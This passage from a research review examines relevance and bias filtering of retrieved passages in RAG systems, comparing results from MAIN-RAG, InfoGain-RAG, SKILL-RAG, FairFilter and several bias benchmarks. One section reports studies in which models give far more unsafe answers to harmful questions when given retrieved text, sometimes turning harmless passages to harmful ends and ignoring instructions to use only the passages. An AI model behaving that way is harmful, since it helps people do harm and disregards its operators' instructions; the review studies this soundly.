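The gains are between 1.0 and 6.3 percentage points, so the 2 to 11% figure is evidently relative to plain RAG's score. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge with Llama 3, which scored lower with plain retrieval than with no passages. About half of the 6.3 points only make up that loss.

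MAIN-RAG also sorts the passages it keeps, so some of the benefit credited to the filter may come from the sorting. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order of the passages, Mistral's score on PopQA fell from 58.9 to 53.5, below plain RAG. In the other five comparisons, reversing the order lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The judge has no safeguard against a passage that gives a good answer to the wrong question. When asked for Andreas Rüdiger's occupation, MAIN-RAG kept one passage about Johannes Andreas Rüdiger, an eighteenth-century philosopher, and another about Antonio Rüdiger, a footballer, and its final answer was "footballer". The judge's instructions also don't address prejudice. The opinion page meets both conditions because it gives specific figures and an answer could come directly from them.

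The method also takes 41 model calls for 20 passages (20 to the predictor, 20 to the judge and one to the final predictor), while plain RAG takes one. A single judge scores each passage and there is no vote, although Chang and colleagues credit "inter-agent consensus".

In their results, Self-RAG scored well above MAIN-RAG on ARC-Challenge, but most of that advantage seems to come from its training examples. Self-RAG, using the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 67.3, while the same Llama 2 scored 65.8 when fine-tuned on the same data without retrieved passages or self-critique. On PopQA, where a model needs outside facts, Self-RAG beat the fine-tuned model by 6.2 points.

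### How much filtering adds by itself

To isolate the effect of a filter, an experiment has to hold the ranking fixed and switch only the filter on and off. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) includes such a test. Its measure of a passage's worth is very close to the usefulness score u defined earlier, but it uses probabilities where u uses right and wrong:

gain(d) = P(correct answer | question, d) − P(correct answer | question)

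A passage's gain is how much it raises the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.2 from memory and 0.8 with the passage, the gain is 0.6. Calculating the gain requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be done for a live question. Instead, the developers calculated gains for passages retrieved for 110,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a 335-million-parameter reranker to predict which passages would help. They sorted most of the passages into three groups: about 70,000 were clearly helpful (a gain above 0.5), about 150,000 were clearly harmful (a gain below −0.2), and 1.2 million made almost no difference.

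At answering time the reranker sorts 100 retrieved passages, and the filter drops those that score below 0.2, though it always leaves at least two. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Generator | Plain RAG | Reranked | Reranked and filtered | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.9 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.9 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 2.7 |
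| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.7 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 3.4 |

Reranking alone adds 13 to 16 points, and the filter adds a modest but consistent 1.1 to 3.6 more. However, the filter is a specialist model trained on the same kind of question as the test, so its gain is weak evidence of how well an ordinary generator would do when simply prompted to judge passages.

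SKILL-RAG is closer to self-filtering, since one trained model judges the passages. Isoda first samples several answers to each training question to measure the model's accuracy on it. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reply "Yes, I know" or "No, I don't know" accordingly. The reward is 2 × accuracy − 1 for a correct answer, 1 − 2 × accuracy for an admission of ignorance, and always −1 for a confident wrong answer. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, the reward is 0.8 for a correct "Yes" and −0.8 for a "No".

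The filter splits the retrieved text into sentences or other short segments and pairs each one with the question. It keeps a segment if that segment makes the model more likely to reply "Yes, I know", even if the probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.31.

SKILL-RAG beat plain RAG by 1.0 to 2.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.6 to 2.3 points with the newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Self-RAG scored slightly higher than SKILL-RAG in five of the eight comparisons and slightly lower in three, so the scores don't support Isoda's claim that SKILL-RAG consistently outperforms earlier methods.

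A sentence-level filter could keep the opinion page's figures and drop its conclusion, but SKILL-RAG selects sentences by how confident they make the model. A claim that women lack the mind for computing might well raise a model's confidence that it can explain why few women took the degree, so the filter could keep that claim.

None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that shorter prompts are easier to answer from, regardless of which passages are removed. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) has a design that would. GPT-4.1 judges whether each passage supports an answer, and the filter removes passages that fail this check. For each passage the filter removes, a control removes one with the same relevance grade and a similar rank and length. If answers improve more with the filter than with the control, the choice of passages must explain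 the difference. Two human annotators found evidence in 10 and 11 of 14 passages that had failed the check, so GPT-4.1's judgments were too strict.

### When better ranking doesn't give better answers

The case for filtering usually starts with the finding that retrieving too many passages can lower accuracy. In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) gradually increased the number of passages. The chance that the retrieved set included the evidence necessarily kept rising, but accuracy rose only at first, then fell as the extra passages brought in more irrelevant, repetitive and conflicting text.

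A filter might therefore let a system retrieve many passages for coverage and read only a few. Chen and colleagues do this inside the model, by giving every retrieved token a weight before its content reaches the generator. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, token weighting averaged 25.2 across four question sets, against 24.1 for a version that weighted whole passages. But the whole-passage version did better on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one source, scoring 23.0 to 20.4.

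Relevance may also be the wrong criterion for selecting passages. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of ordering passages, including a yes/no probability score. It measured ranking quality with NDCG, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top, and answer quality with F1, the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. Both metrics run from 0 to 1.

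Their own method, information-gain pruning, asks the generator nothing about relevance. It measures how uncertain the model is while writing an answer. At each step the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the K likeliest, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

uncertainty at one step = −Σ p × log p ÷ log K

The method averages uncertainty over up to 32 steps, with and without the passage. The passage's score is how much it lowers this average. If the average falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the score is 0.10, and the system keeps the passage because the score exceeds a threshold of, say, 0.05.

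These are the results for 2,724 questions from Natural Questions, answered by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Method | NDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | NDCG, five passages | F1, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no score | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Trained relevance reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Information-gain pruning, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

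Pruning produces the best answers of the methods in the table, even though it has the worst relevance ranking. Song and colleagues conclude that relevance poorly predicts what helps a generator, and that the benefit comes from dropping passages rather than reordering them.

The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger than for the first. When five passages are retrieved and all five are allowed, a reranker can only reorder them, so F1 unsurprisingly barely changes. When only one passage is allowed, ranking determines what the model reads, and the trained relevance reranker raised F1 from 0.176 to 0.221. Better relevance brought better answers among the methods that ranked by relevance, but this pattern did not hold for pruning.

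The comparison also puts the yes/no score at an unfair disadvantage. Song and colleagues used it only to reorder passages, without a threshold for dropping any, so the experiment can't show whether a yes/no filter would have matched information-gain pruning.

Pruning may work partly because the model can answer some questions from memory. With one passage allowed, pruning cut the average Natural Questions prompt from 216 tokens to 104. Each passage was 100 words long, so many prompts must have contained no passage. The comparison doesn't include a score for the model without retrieval, which would show how much the remaining passages contributed.

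Even so, the mismatch does occur with passages that are on topic but inconclusive, or that repeat one another. The filter also needs the right threshold. As Song and colleagues raised the threshold, F1 rose on all five question sets until the threshold reached about 0.05, then fell because the filter had started to remove necessary evidence. They warn that the best value may differ for another generator.

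A filter can do even worse if its score is a poor guide to which passages contain the evidence. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) dropped passages using the retriever's own score, not a language model's judgment. Answer consistency rose by more than 6% in one case and fell by roughly 10% on a set of finance questions. It fell where the retriever often gave the correct source a low score.

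A broader comparison suggests that relevance checks are good at one of their two tasks, which are to help models ignore irrelevant passages and use relevant ones. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques for controlling how models use retrieved text, on eleven models and three datasets. In one technique, separate agents judge whether a passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it, and the model can then correct itself. Each question came with a single passage, which was relevant, irrelevant, or relevant but in conflict with what the model remembered. If the passage was irrelevant, a model scored by giving the same answer as it had from memory. Otherwise, it scored by giving the answer in the passage.

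The agents clearly improved results on irrelevant passages but helped little on relevant ones. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the agents resisted 73% of irrelevant passages and followed 59% of relevant ones. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter version resisted 46% of irrelevant passages and followed 74% of relevant ones. On the two more realistic datasets, every technique's net gain was close to zero when averaged over all three kinds of passage.

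Many of the conflicting passages are deliberately false, such as one that puts Barack Obama's birthplace in France, and models lost marks for rejecting these false passages. The fact-checking dataset has only about 17 irrelevant passages among its 4,302 test cases, so the agents' 94% score on them with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 amounts to 16 out of 17. The Natural Questions result is much more reliable. It covers more than 1,600 irrelevant passages, which are hard to spot because they came from the same Wikipedia page as the answer.

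### How single verdicts break a chain of evidence

One of the question sets that Yoran and colleagues used includes a question about where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died. Suppose the retriever finds one passage that names her father as Charles I, Duke of Bourbon, but doesn't mention his death, and another that records Charles's death at Moulins but doesn't mention Isabella.

A judge that sees each passage separately could reasonably reject both, because the first gives no place of death and nothing in the second connects Charles with the question. Rejecting both would remove the information needed to answer. Each passage has a usefulness of 0 by itself, but the pair has a usefulness of 1. The leave-one-out value used by Deng and colleagues would show that both passages are needed, because removing either one from the full set makes the answer wrong.

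Screening is more likely to remove a necessary passage when an answer depends on more of them. If a judge independently keeps each necessary passage with a probability of 0.9, it keeps both passages for a two-step answer 81% of the time, but all four for a four-step answer only 66% of the time.

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) found this pattern in HotpotQA. Comparison questions in HotpotQA ask about two named subjects, such as which of two people was born first. Bridge questions, like the one about Isabella, require finding one fact to know what to look up next. Filtering the text slightly improved the models' first answers to comparison questions but made their first answers to bridge questions very poor. The paper attributes this decline to filtering out too much text, and smaller models declined more than larger ones.

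MAIN-RAG's prompt could fail in the same way, because it tells the judge to object when a passage does not contain the answer. Chang and colleagues tested mostly on questions that one good passage can settle, so their gains may not carry over to questions that require linking several passages. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method also scores each passage separately and does not account for passages that a model needs together.

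A developer can reduce the risk by changing the question the judge is asked. Yoran and colleagues have the model break a hard question into simpler ones and retrieve a passage for each, so that the passage about Charles's death answers a question about Charles. A developer can also ask the judge whether a passage supplies any step towards the answer. That wording will let in more irrelevant text, but it seems worthwhile when the questions are complex.

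### Whether stronger models still benefit

Filtering may matter less as generators improve, because a stronger model should be better at ignoring irrelevant text and can answer more questions without retrieval. But if the model does its own filtering, a stronger one is also better at judging passages.

In results up to 2025, large models still benefited from relevance checks. In the *InfoGain-RAG* test, filtering added 3.4 points for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, and 2.6 for the smallest, with 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest gained more than the largest, 3.6 points compared with 2.7. Reranking and filtering together raised GPT-4.1 from 58.6% to 76.4% on TriviaQA, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 60.4% to 75.2%.

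Those last gains probably overstate how much filtering helps a strong model. *InfoGain-RAG* reports no scores without retrieval, and 58.6% is suspiciously low for GPT-4.1. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the far weaker Llama 3 8B scored 68.4% on TriviaQA from memory, though the marking was more lenient. Poor passages may have made GPT-4.1 much less accurate than it would have been without retrieval, in which case much of the improvement came from undoing that harm. SKILL-RAG found the opposite pattern to the Llama results, with the newer of its two generators gaining less on all four question sets.

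The newest generators tested in *InfoGain-RAG*, SKILL-RAG and *CUB* were released in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It is not known whether 2026 models still gain a few points from a relevance check. An experiment to find out would need to include the score without retrieval, which several of these experiments omit.

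## Experiments with collections of known bias: how much a perfect filter could achieve

A bias check can only prevent harm that biased passages cause. To measure that harm, researchers build collections with known bias, ask a model the same questions with each collection, and compare the answers. The results with a completely unbiased collection show what a system would achieve if its bias check never made a mistake.

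### What a clean collection leaves behind

Hu and colleagues built collections for three tasks. For one task, models read records of American students who took the PISA school test, then predicted whether another student's reading score was high or low. The fair records were real, while in the unfair ones every girl had a high score and every boy a low one.

Another task used BBQ, the benchmark of short stories about two people. Fair passages were stories that included the facts needed to answer, followed by the correct answer, while unfair passages were ambiguous stories followed by the stereotyped answer. In the third task, models continued a conversation that opened with a line such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother", and an automated scorer rated their replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The passages for this task were dialogues written by a small language model. Those with toxicity scores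 below 0.1 counted as fair and those above 0.5 as unfair.

The retriever returned five passages per question. Hu and colleagues raised the share of unfair passages in each collection from 0 to 100% in steps of 20, and most models' answers became less fair as it rose, with harm already visible at 20%. The BBQ score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 0.6 with a clean collection to 6.8 at 20% and 12.4 at 100%. The true shares may have been lower than these labels, because the paper's pseudocode for BBQ adds unfair passages in proportion to the number of fair ones, so a collection labelled 100% would be only half unfair.

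A fifth of the passages that a real filter keeps could easily be biased. Suppose half of a collection is biased and the bias check makes the errors assumed in the theory above, flagging 80% of biased passages and 20% of fair ones. Out of 100 passages, the filter would keep 10 biased ones and 40 fair ones, so 20% of the passages it keeps would be biased.

A perfect filter would reach the clean condition. The share of the added bias that it removes is

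share removed = (bias with unfair collection − bias with clean collection) ÷ (bias with unfair collection − bias without retrieval)

At 100%, retrieving from the clean collection adds no bias. Hu and colleagues don't calculate this share, but their scores for four open models allow it:

| Task | Generator | No retrieval | Clean collection | Unfair collection | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
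| School scores (gap between the sexes) | Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.119 | 0.452 | 85% |
| School scores | Qwen3 14B | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.345 | 67% |
| School scores | Mistral Nemo | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.290 | 83% |
| BBQ (bias score) | Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 29% |
| BBQ | Qwen3 14B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 98% |
| BBQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 7.4 | 3.5 | None; the clean collection was worse |
| Conversation (toxicity) | Qwen3 8B | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.178 | 69% |
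| Conversation | Mistral Nemo | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 42% |

A perfect filter would remove most of the added bias in the school task. On BBQ, it would remove nearly all of the added bias for one model and none for another. In every row, models using the clean collection were still less fair than they were without retrieval.

Some of the gap between the sexes that remains in the school task may reflect accurate prediction. Girls generally do better than boys in PISA reading tests, so a model that learns from real records should predict high scores for girls more often. This still disadvantages boys who read well. Among students whose real scores were high, the gap in Qwen3 8B's predictions grew from 4 to 15 percentage points with the clean collection.

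### Why clean passages lead to more guessing

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to models becoming more confident when they have retrieved text to draw on. The models then choose "unknown" less often, although it is the fair answer when a story is ambiguous. GPT-4o gave the stereotyped answer to 220 of 1,046 BBQ questions without retrieval, 330 with the clean collection and 360 with the unfair one. A perfect filter would therefore have prevented only 30 of the 140 stereotyped answers added by retrieval from the unfair collection. For GPT-4o mini the counts were 224, 354 and 340, so the clean collection led to slightly more stereotyped answers than the unfair one.

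The design of the clean passages probably exaggerates this effect. Each one ends with a question and a definite answer. In one printed example, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to a child or to an elderly mother, and the question is who was reckless. Without retrieval, the model answered that this was not known. After receiving five clean passages, including a nearly identical story about a daughter caught drinking and driving, it named the elderly mother. The passages serve as worked examples in which "unknown" is never the right answer. Testing a clean collection that included some ambiguous stories, correctly answered "unknown", would show how much of the effect comes from the format.

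The counts also combine ambiguous stories with stories that supply the facts. In the second kind, the stereotyped answer is sometimes correct, so some of the extra stereotyped answers may be right.

Even so, ordinary text has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues used the opening words of Wikipedia articles as passages. When neither of two items was relevant to a topic, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chose "neither" 52% of the time without retrieval and only 22% of the time with plain RAG. When the test compared Europeans with non-Europeans, the figure fell from 55% to 24%. The wrong choices between the two items also became less balanced in the version about gender, where women's share of them rose from 53% to 58%.

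### Stereotypes and their opposites

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), who are not the group behind FairFilter, tested passages without worked answers. They used 64,142 single sentences about gender, age, race and religion from nine existing datasets. The sentences come in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same claim about men, which let them build one collection of stereotypes, one of counter-stereotypes and one of both.

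The retriever supplied ten sentences with each BBQ question. For ambiguous stories, the bias score is

bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all answers

and here it runs from −100 to 100. The table gives the bias score on questions about gender, followed by the percentage of correct "unknown" answers. The Qwen2.5 models are the versions trained to follow instructions, and o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model.

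| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotypes | Both | Counter-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.4 / 68% | 23.9 / 57% | 15.2 / 52% | 6.4 / 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 / 81% | 24.0 / 63% | 15.4 / 63% | 10.2 / 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.4 / 97% | 4.6 / 87% | −3.1 / 90% | −8.4 / 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.5 / 98% | 12.2 / 86% | 5.8 / 89% | 0.8 / 84% |
| o4-mini | 2.1 / 96% | 9.7 / 86% | 7.2 / 86% | 4.8 / 80% |

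Stereotyped passages raised the gender score of all 16 models tested, even though the prompts warned that the passages might contain stereotypes. Larger models were not reliably less affected. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen started out almost unbiased, but its score rose by nearly 13 points, about twice as much as the 3-billion-parameter version's. Passages had much less influence when the story supplied the facts, so the risk is mainly in questions that the model should decline to answer.

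Models also chose "unknown" less often with every collection, whatever its slant. A bias score near zero can therefore be misleading, because stereotyped guesses and their reverse can cancel out. With counter-stereotypes, the largest Qwen scored 0.8 but answered "unknown" only 84% of the time. If the rest of its answers named a person, about 8.3% of all its answers were stereotyped and 7.5% were the reverse. Without retrieval, it guessed far less often, and only about 0.6% of its answers were stereotyped.

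A filter that deleted only the stereotypes would move a system from the mixed collection to the counter-stereotyped one. Zhang and colleagues also tested intermediate mixtures, lowering the stereotyped share from 100% to zero in steps of 25 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24.0 to 20.7, 15.4, 11.5 and 10.2. Each step reduced the bias, which is encouraging for imperfect filters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, however, deleting the stereotypes from an even mixture moved the score from −3.1 to −8.4, further from zero. A filter that removes only one kind of claim from a mixed collection can therefore bias answers in the opposite direction.

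Retrieving fewer passages may not reduce bias. Averaged over three models, bias rose sharply with just three passages, then levelled off or fell beyond five. Wu and colleagues likewise found that a tilt towards women was strongest with one passage and almost gone with five. The cause may differ, because the passages in Wu's study described real people, and a larger set is more likely to include both sexes.

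The effect of stereotypes also appeared in Chinese and Japanese. Average gender bias across five models rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese, although the passages were machine-translated from English.

### When bias about one group affects answers about another

A developer might screen only for the best-known prejudices, such as racism and sexism. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of such partial screening by combining fair BBQ passages about one category with unfair passages about another. GPT-4o became less fair on questions about race when the unfair passages concerned nationality or sexual orientation, and less fair on questions about gender when they concerned disability or physical appearance. GPT-4o mini showed no consistent pattern.

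Their full results for Qwen3 8B look more like noise. Of the 110 pairings of a category of unfair passages with a tested category, bias rose in 38, fell in 35 and did not change in 37. Some changes were large, such as a rise of 40 points on sexual orientation after unfair passages about gender identity. But scores in that category move only in steps of 10 points, so a few answers probably produced the whole rise.

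Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They asked questions about sexual orientation, physical appearance, nationality and disability, which their collection did not cover, so the retrieved stereotypes were about other categories. Bias on ambiguous stories rose in seven of eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The largest rise was from 10.8 to 23.5, on physical appearance with Qwen2.5 7B. About 68% of the sentences retrieved for questions about nationality concerned race, which suggests that retrievers return prejudice about related subjects when the collection has none about the subject itself. A bias check limited to the group in the question would miss these passages.

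### Summarising, reranking and retrieving less often

Hu and colleagues also tested ways of treating an unfair collection without cleaning it by hand. These are the toxicity scores for the conversation task:

| Treatment of the unfair collection | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| Rerank by relevance | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Summarise the passages | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Reranking had no effect, which is unsurprising because it considers only relevance. The summariser, a language model told only to write a concise summary, cut the toxicity of the retrieved text from 0.714 to 0.202. Hu and colleagues suggest that its safety training led it to leave out the offensive material. With a summariser, GPT-4o scored 0.031 on the clean collection too, so cleaning the collection brought no further improvement.

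They also filtered the passages with two moderation tools, which is similar to self-filtering except that an outside tool judges the passages. For GPT-4o mini, the filters reduced toxicity from 0.062 to 0.051 and 0.055. An instruction to answer with care and avoid prejudice reduced it to 0.034 without removing any passages. One of the moderation tools was the scorer that had originally labelled the passages unfair, so poor detection is unlikely to explain that filter's modest effect.

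Zhang and colleagues found that summarising the retrieved passages helped on BBQ too, this time with an instruction to be neutral. It lowered GPT-3.5's bias score with stereotyped passages from 14.5 to 6.4, close to its score of 5.2 without retrieval. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell less, from 24.0 to 18.3. Training three models on pairs of more and less biased replies reduced bias by only 1.3 to 4.6 points. Accuracy on BBQ did not fall, but these tests don't show whether the summaries kept useful facts, because the answers to BBQ questions never depend on the retrieved passages.

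Methods designed to improve relevance gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested Corrective RAG, which discards poor results and searches again, but limited the second search to the same collection. With stereotyped passages, Qwen2.5 7B scored 30.0 with Corrective RAG and 24.0 with plain RAG. The second search may have just found prejudiced passages that were more relevant to the question. Compared with plain RAG, Self-RAG, which they retrained on the same Qwen model, lowered the score from 24.0 to 17.6 with stereotyped passages but raised it from 10.2 to 16.5 with counter-stereotyped passages.

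Wu and colleagues compared the parts of a RAG system and concluded that the retriever matters most for fairness. Compressing the retrieved text and deciding whether to retrieve at all had little effect in their comparison. But they drew this conclusion from questions where both items were relevant, and even plain RAG had a disparity of only −0.02 on those questions, which left little to improve.

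Selective retrieval looks more valuable on the questions where neither item was relevant:

| Method | Correct "neither" answers | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52% | 0.06 |
| Plain RAG | 22% | 0.17 |
| Compressed passages | 25% | 0.18 |
| Selective retrieval (a method called SKR) | 35% | 0.03 |

SKR recovered nearly half of the lost "neither" answers by skipping some searches, and its disparity was even smaller than that of the model without retrieval. SKR did not improve fairness in the version about Europeans and non-Europeans, where its disparity was −0.07 and plain RAG's was −0.05.

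The order of the passages also affects the disparity. Wu and colleagues gave the generator the correct passages for both items and changed only which came first. The disparity was −0.01 with the woman's passage first and −0.13 with the man's first. Accuracy was about 96% either way. Both passages are relevant and neither is prejudiced, so a filter for relevance and bias should keep both.

### Why one experiment found that retrieval reduces bias

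Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 sentences with a missing word and two candidates, one stereotyped and one not. The retriever added five passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia or from a sample of the web. The bias score for each sentence is

bias = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

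Without retrieval, the average score was 2.72, meaning the model gave the stereotyped word about 15 times the probability of the other. Retrieval lowered the score to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web, or about 10 times the probability. Bias fell in nine of ten categories and rose for socioeconomic status.

Asking the model to reason step by step before answering reversed the improvement. With reasoning, the average was 2.77 without retrieval, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with the web. The reasoning seems to have affected the answers. When Parihar and Cheng cut explanations short in a small sample, the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full explanation only 60% of the time.

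The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| Experiment | Retrieved passages | Can the model decline to choose? | Effect of retrieval on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, BBQ | Stories that end with an answer | Yes | Mostly up, even with clean passages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single sentences about social groups | Yes | Up with stereotypes, usually down with their opposites |
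| Wu and colleagues, gender | Openings of Wikipedia articles | Yes | Little change if both items are relevant, up if neither is |
| Parihar and Cheng, missing words | Longer Wikipedia and web passages | No | Down for Llama, slightly up for Mistral |

The most obvious difference is that ordinary encyclopedia text will usually contain far fewer stereotypes than a collection made of them, and it may give the model other information to base its choice on. The missing-word test also has no "unknown" option, so it cannot detect the main harm that Hu and colleagues found with clean passages.

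The measure itself may explain much of the rest. The formula sets negative differences to zero, so the score depends on how confident the model is as well as on which word it prefers. For example, if two sentences have differences of 2 and −2, the average score is 1. If the model becomes twice as confident in both choices, the differences become 4 and −4 and the average doubles to 2, even though the model prefers the stereotype as often as before. Irrelevant passages could therefore lower the score by making the model less confident, and reasoning could raise it by making the model more confident. Counting how often the model chose each word would show whether its preferences changed as well.

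Parihar and Cheng found that scores also fell on two other benchmarks, including HolisticBias, the source of the opening lines in Hu and colleagues' conversation task. But Parihar and Cheng measured how much the emotions in the replies varied between social groups, whereas Hu and colleagues measured toxicity, and replies can become more uniform while also becoming more toxic. The choice of model also matters, since retrieval raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral's average on the missing-word test from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with the web.

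Their results suggest that retrieval does not always increase bias. For a system that searches ordinary reference works, a bias check may have little biased text to remove.

### Harmful answers from harmless passages

Some bias checks also screen for harmful content, such as help with crime. Here too, models can give harmful responses even when the collection is clean. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Most of the models gave many more unsafe responses with retrieval. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

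Two automated judges found nothing harmful in 94.7% of the retrieved sets of passages, yet Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of the questions with those sets. If a perfect filter removed the harmful passages from the remaining sets, and Llama 3 then gave unsafe responses to those questions at the same rate, the overall rate would drop only from 9.2% to 7.9%. This drop is about 15% of the increase that retrieval caused.

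An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. Often it also added its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

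Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by choosing the passages themselves. For each of 346 harmful questions, a model received no passages, a set that included the harmful answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless text. The table shows how often five small open models answered the harmful question correctly:

| Generator | No passages | Answer included | On topic, no answer | Random |
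|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

A perfect filter would move the results from the second column to the third, removing most of the harm. Automated safety judgments showed a similar pattern. With on-topic passages, unsafe responses fell back to about the level without retrieval, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. They remained slightly above that level for Phi and clearly above it for Qwen, which would say that the passages lacked the answer and then give one from memory.

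This result is much more favorable to filtering than the earlier one, probably in part because the questions differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and they left out requests for harmful content or specialist advice. An and colleagues included misinformation, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, where a model can do harm even with innocent material. The models also differ, and automated safety judges often disagree. Agreement between pairs of the three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

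A passage that contains the harmful answer is also highly relevant to the question, so a relevance check would keep it. If a harm check rejected the passage, a rescue step could bring it back.

### Which harms passage removal can reach

Removing passages is effective against harm that comes directly from the retrieved text, such as stereotypes that sway the answer to an ambiguous question, invented records that favour one sex, and dangerous facts that the model would not otherwise have supplied. Most of these effects shrink as the filter removes more of the harmful passages, so even an imperfect filter is useful.

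Removing passages can't correct a model's own biases or stop it from using harmful knowledge it already has. It also can't correct the influence of passage order, or restore balance when the collection has too little about one group. A summary of harmless passages can still be put to harmful use.

The clean collections understate how many of the lost "unknown" answers a filter could recover. They show the limit for a bias check, which keeps every fair passage. No passage can settle an ambiguous BBQ story, so a perfect relevance check would drop them all and the model would answer as it does without retrieval. The rule "keep if fair and relevant" could therefore recover the lost "unknown" answers, but the rescue rule could not, since it keeps every fair passage.

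## Checking for bias first, then restoring useful passages: the FairFilter experiments

FairFilter implements the rescue rule with two prompts, one for the bias check and one for the rescue step. Zhang and colleagues (not Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala) designed it in April 2025 after finding that retrieval made small language models agree with more stereotypes. Of the seven models they tested, FairFilter sharply reduced agreement in two, but it made the smaller of those two less accurate. In the other five, it had little effect or made the problem worse.

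### How retrieval changed stereotype agreement

The researchers measured how much models agreed with stereotypes, using 1,000 statements from CrowS-Pairs such as "Blacks never tell the truth". Each model had to reply yes or no and give a short reason, first without passages and then with three. BM25 or Contriever selected the passages from Wikipedia or from web pages such as blogs, news and forums.

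This table gives the percentage of statements that each model agreed with:

| Generator | No retrieval | Web, BM25 | Web, Contriever | Wikipedia, BM25 | Wikipedia, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 15.2 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
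| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retrieval raised agreement in 11 of 12 comparisons for the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but lowered it in all 16 comparisons for the other four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's size largely determines whether retrieval makes it less fair. They suggest that small models may rely too heavily on retrieved text, while larger ones interpret it well enough to correct for its bias.

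The two Llama 3 models are the best evidence for this. They belong to the same family, and both agreed with 5.9% of the statements without retrieval. With web pages from Contriever, agreement rose to 25.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and fell to 4.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Size is much harder to isolate in the other comparisons, which mix developers and training methods. The developers of GPT-4o mini and the two GLM models haven't published the models' sizes.

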